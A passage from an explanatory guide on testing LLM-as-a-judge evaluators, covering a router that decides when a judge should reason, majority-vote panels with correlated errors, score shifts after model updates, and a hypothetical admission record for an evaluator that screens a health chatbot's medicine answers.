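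The software's scores agreed poorly with human scores on low-confidence responses, so its confidence was useful for deciding which responses needed human scoring. The random sample was still essential because software can give a wrong score with high confidence, and checking only low-confidence responses would miss those errors. The Texas Education Agency monitored performance on each question daily and used the human scores to update the software during the test period.

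A router can also choose between a judge that uses little compute and one that uses more. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared small Qwen3 models judging pairs of answers with and without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning improved accuracy most on maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse, while using several times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

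They then trained a router called RACER to decide when a judge should reason. An ordinary router maximises average accuracy on its training data within a budget. RACER maximises accuracy under the least favourable mixture of cases within a set distance of the training data, and has to stay within budget under the most expensive one:

maximise (lowest accuracy over nearby mixtures), subject to (highest cost over nearby mixtures) ≤ budget

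To approximate the least favourable mixture, the training procedure gives more weight to cases where the chosen mode was wrong. Each case gets a weight proportional to

exp((average accuracy − rᵢ) / τ)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a correct one. With τ = 0.5, it counts 7.4 times as much. A similar formula gives more weight to expensive cases.

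The table shows accuracy averaged over three benchmarks that the routers hadn't trained on. The budget was four times the cost of never reasoning.

| Judge | Best rival router | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% | 90.0% |

These gains are small, and for the smallest and largest judges RACER also used slightly more of the budget than the best rival. Its protection against overspending may be more useful. In a test where the new cases were more expensive than the training cases, a version that guarded only against high costs stayed within budget but was less accurate than the ordinary router.

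RACER chooses between two modes of one model, so these results don't show how well it would choose between evaluators for different dimensions. It also prepares only for different mixtures of the cases in its training data. If those data contain no answers in Swahili, reweighting them can't prepare the router for Swahili. Zhang and colleagues add that guarding against too wide a range of mixtures makes the router overcautious, so it selects the reasoning mode too rarely.

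### Panels and shared errors

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 64 chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people graded the replies on seven criteria and settled their disagreements by discussion. The panel's kappa with this human consensus was 0.74, no better than that of its best member, Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.75). The other two members, Qwen 32B and Kimi K2, scored 0.68 and 0.56.

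The panel's kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. The lowest kappa for any single judge on any criterion was also 0.34, so the panel's worst-dimension score was no higher than any member's. These values are imprecise because there were only 64 replies per criterion. The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

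Majority voting reduces errors that judges make independently. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But suppose each judge has a 95% chance of being right on easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and a 20% chance on hard ones. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 81.5% of the time. Voting raises accuracy to 99% on the easy cases but lowers it to 10% on the hard ones, where most of the judges usually make the same mistake. Adding more judges would push accuracy on the hard cases towards zero.

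Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors were related when one model voted repeatedly on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. They predicted the accuracy of each panel by letting the chance of a correct vote vary from case to case according to a beta distribution, with

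α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

where p is the accuracy of one vote and ρ is the correlation. If p is 80% and ρ is 0.7, three votes are right only 80.5% of the time. These predictions had a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independent errors. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

The voting rule matters too. The table shows three judges that err independently, each catching 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones.

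| Rule | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the three flags | 99% | 14% |
| At least two flag | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three flag | 51% | 0.01% |

A service worried about missed warnings might let any judge raise a flag, while MagicSchool required every run to agree before raising one because its analysts were overwhelmed. When judges make the same errors, a panel performs more like a single judge, whichever voting rule it uses. The tester should therefore treat a panel and its voting rule as a new evaluator and test it on every dimension.

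### After a model or prompt update

An approval applies only to the exact evaluator tested. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day because the provider had upgraded a judge model. The chatbot's answers hadn't become less accurate, but the team had to spend time establishing that.

Newer versions of a model aren't reliably better evaluators. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured agreement on essay scores, using weighted kappa, across five model updates. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised kappa by between 0.025 and 0.059, but moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by between 0.090 and 0.128. Kappa also changed measurably in two of the other three updates.

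Larger models aren't better on every kind of case. When Yang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but stayed at about 77% on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. A tester who checked the replacement only on LLMBar would have expected an improvement everywhere.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three updates by having the old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows how much each update changed the average score, in standard deviations, and what share of the top 30% of proposals changed.

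| Update | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a person reading them might not have noticed the problem. It also still distinguished good work from bad in a test on code reviews, so a check on code would have missed the failure.

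Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on stored cases before deploying it. If most scores have bunched together, the deployer should withhold the new version. If the order of the cases has changed by more than repeated runs of one version would explain, the deployer should rescore earlier outputs. If all scores have shifted by a similar amount, adjusting them is enough. Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen update as mainly a similar shift in all scores, but an adjustment that preserved the order of the old scores couldn't have restored the 37% of top proposals that changed. Ordinary variation between runs probably caused some of those changes.

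A check of this size can signal a problem, but it is too small to show that an evaluator still passes its gates. To show that, the tester has to run the new version on the full set of labelled cases and compare each dimension separately. If the team revises the prompt until the evaluator passes on those cases, the final test has to use new ones. Some providers also change a model without changing its name, so the deployer should request a dated version or run a few labelled cases every day.

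### An admission record

The record below is for a hypothetical evaluator that screens answers about medicines from a health service's chatbot. The service set the limits before testing. Each bound allows a 1% chance of error, so the chance of any mistaken pass across the five gates is at most about 5%.

| Gate | Limit | Result | Confidence bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses caught | At least 95% | 294 of 300 (98.0%) | At least 95.1% | Pass |
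| Dangerous interactions caught | At least 90% | 285 of 300 (95.0%) | At least 91.2% | Pass |
| Missing referrals caught | At least 90% | 287 of 300 (95.7%) | At least 92.0% | Pass |
| Inadequate warnings caught | At least 90% | 246 of 300 (82.0%) | At most 86.6% | Fail |
| Sound answers flagged | At most 10% | 24 of 400 (6.0%) | At most 9.4% | Pass |

The four catch rates average 92.7%, so a 90% limit on the average would have admitted the evaluator without restrictions.

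| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Admit for doses, interactions and referrals. Reject for warnings. |
| Evaluator | Model version of 12 October 2026, prompt 7, rubric 3, randomness set to zero, parser 2 |
| Permitted use | English answers to adults' questions, written by chatbot version 4 |
| Excluded use | Questions about children, answers in other languages, answers from any other chatbot |
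| Human work | A pharmacist checks the warning in every answer without seeing the evaluator's verdict, and reads every flagged answer in full. |
| Reference labels | Two pharmacists labelled each answer and a third settled disagreements. Their lowest alpha was 0.71, on warnings. The service had required 0.65. |
| Alternatives tried | A second model also failed on warnings. A panel of both caught 84% of inadequate warnings. |
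| Known weakness | The evaluator often accepts a general caution in place of the specific warning required. |
| Monitoring | Pharmacists fully review a random 2% of passed answers. Two wrong doses in one month suspend the approval. |
| Full retest | After any change to the model, prompt, rubric, settings or parser, or to the chatbot |
| Stored evidence | Labelled cases, raw replies, unreadable replies and the rule for handling them |
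| Responsible person | Chief pharmacist |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027 |
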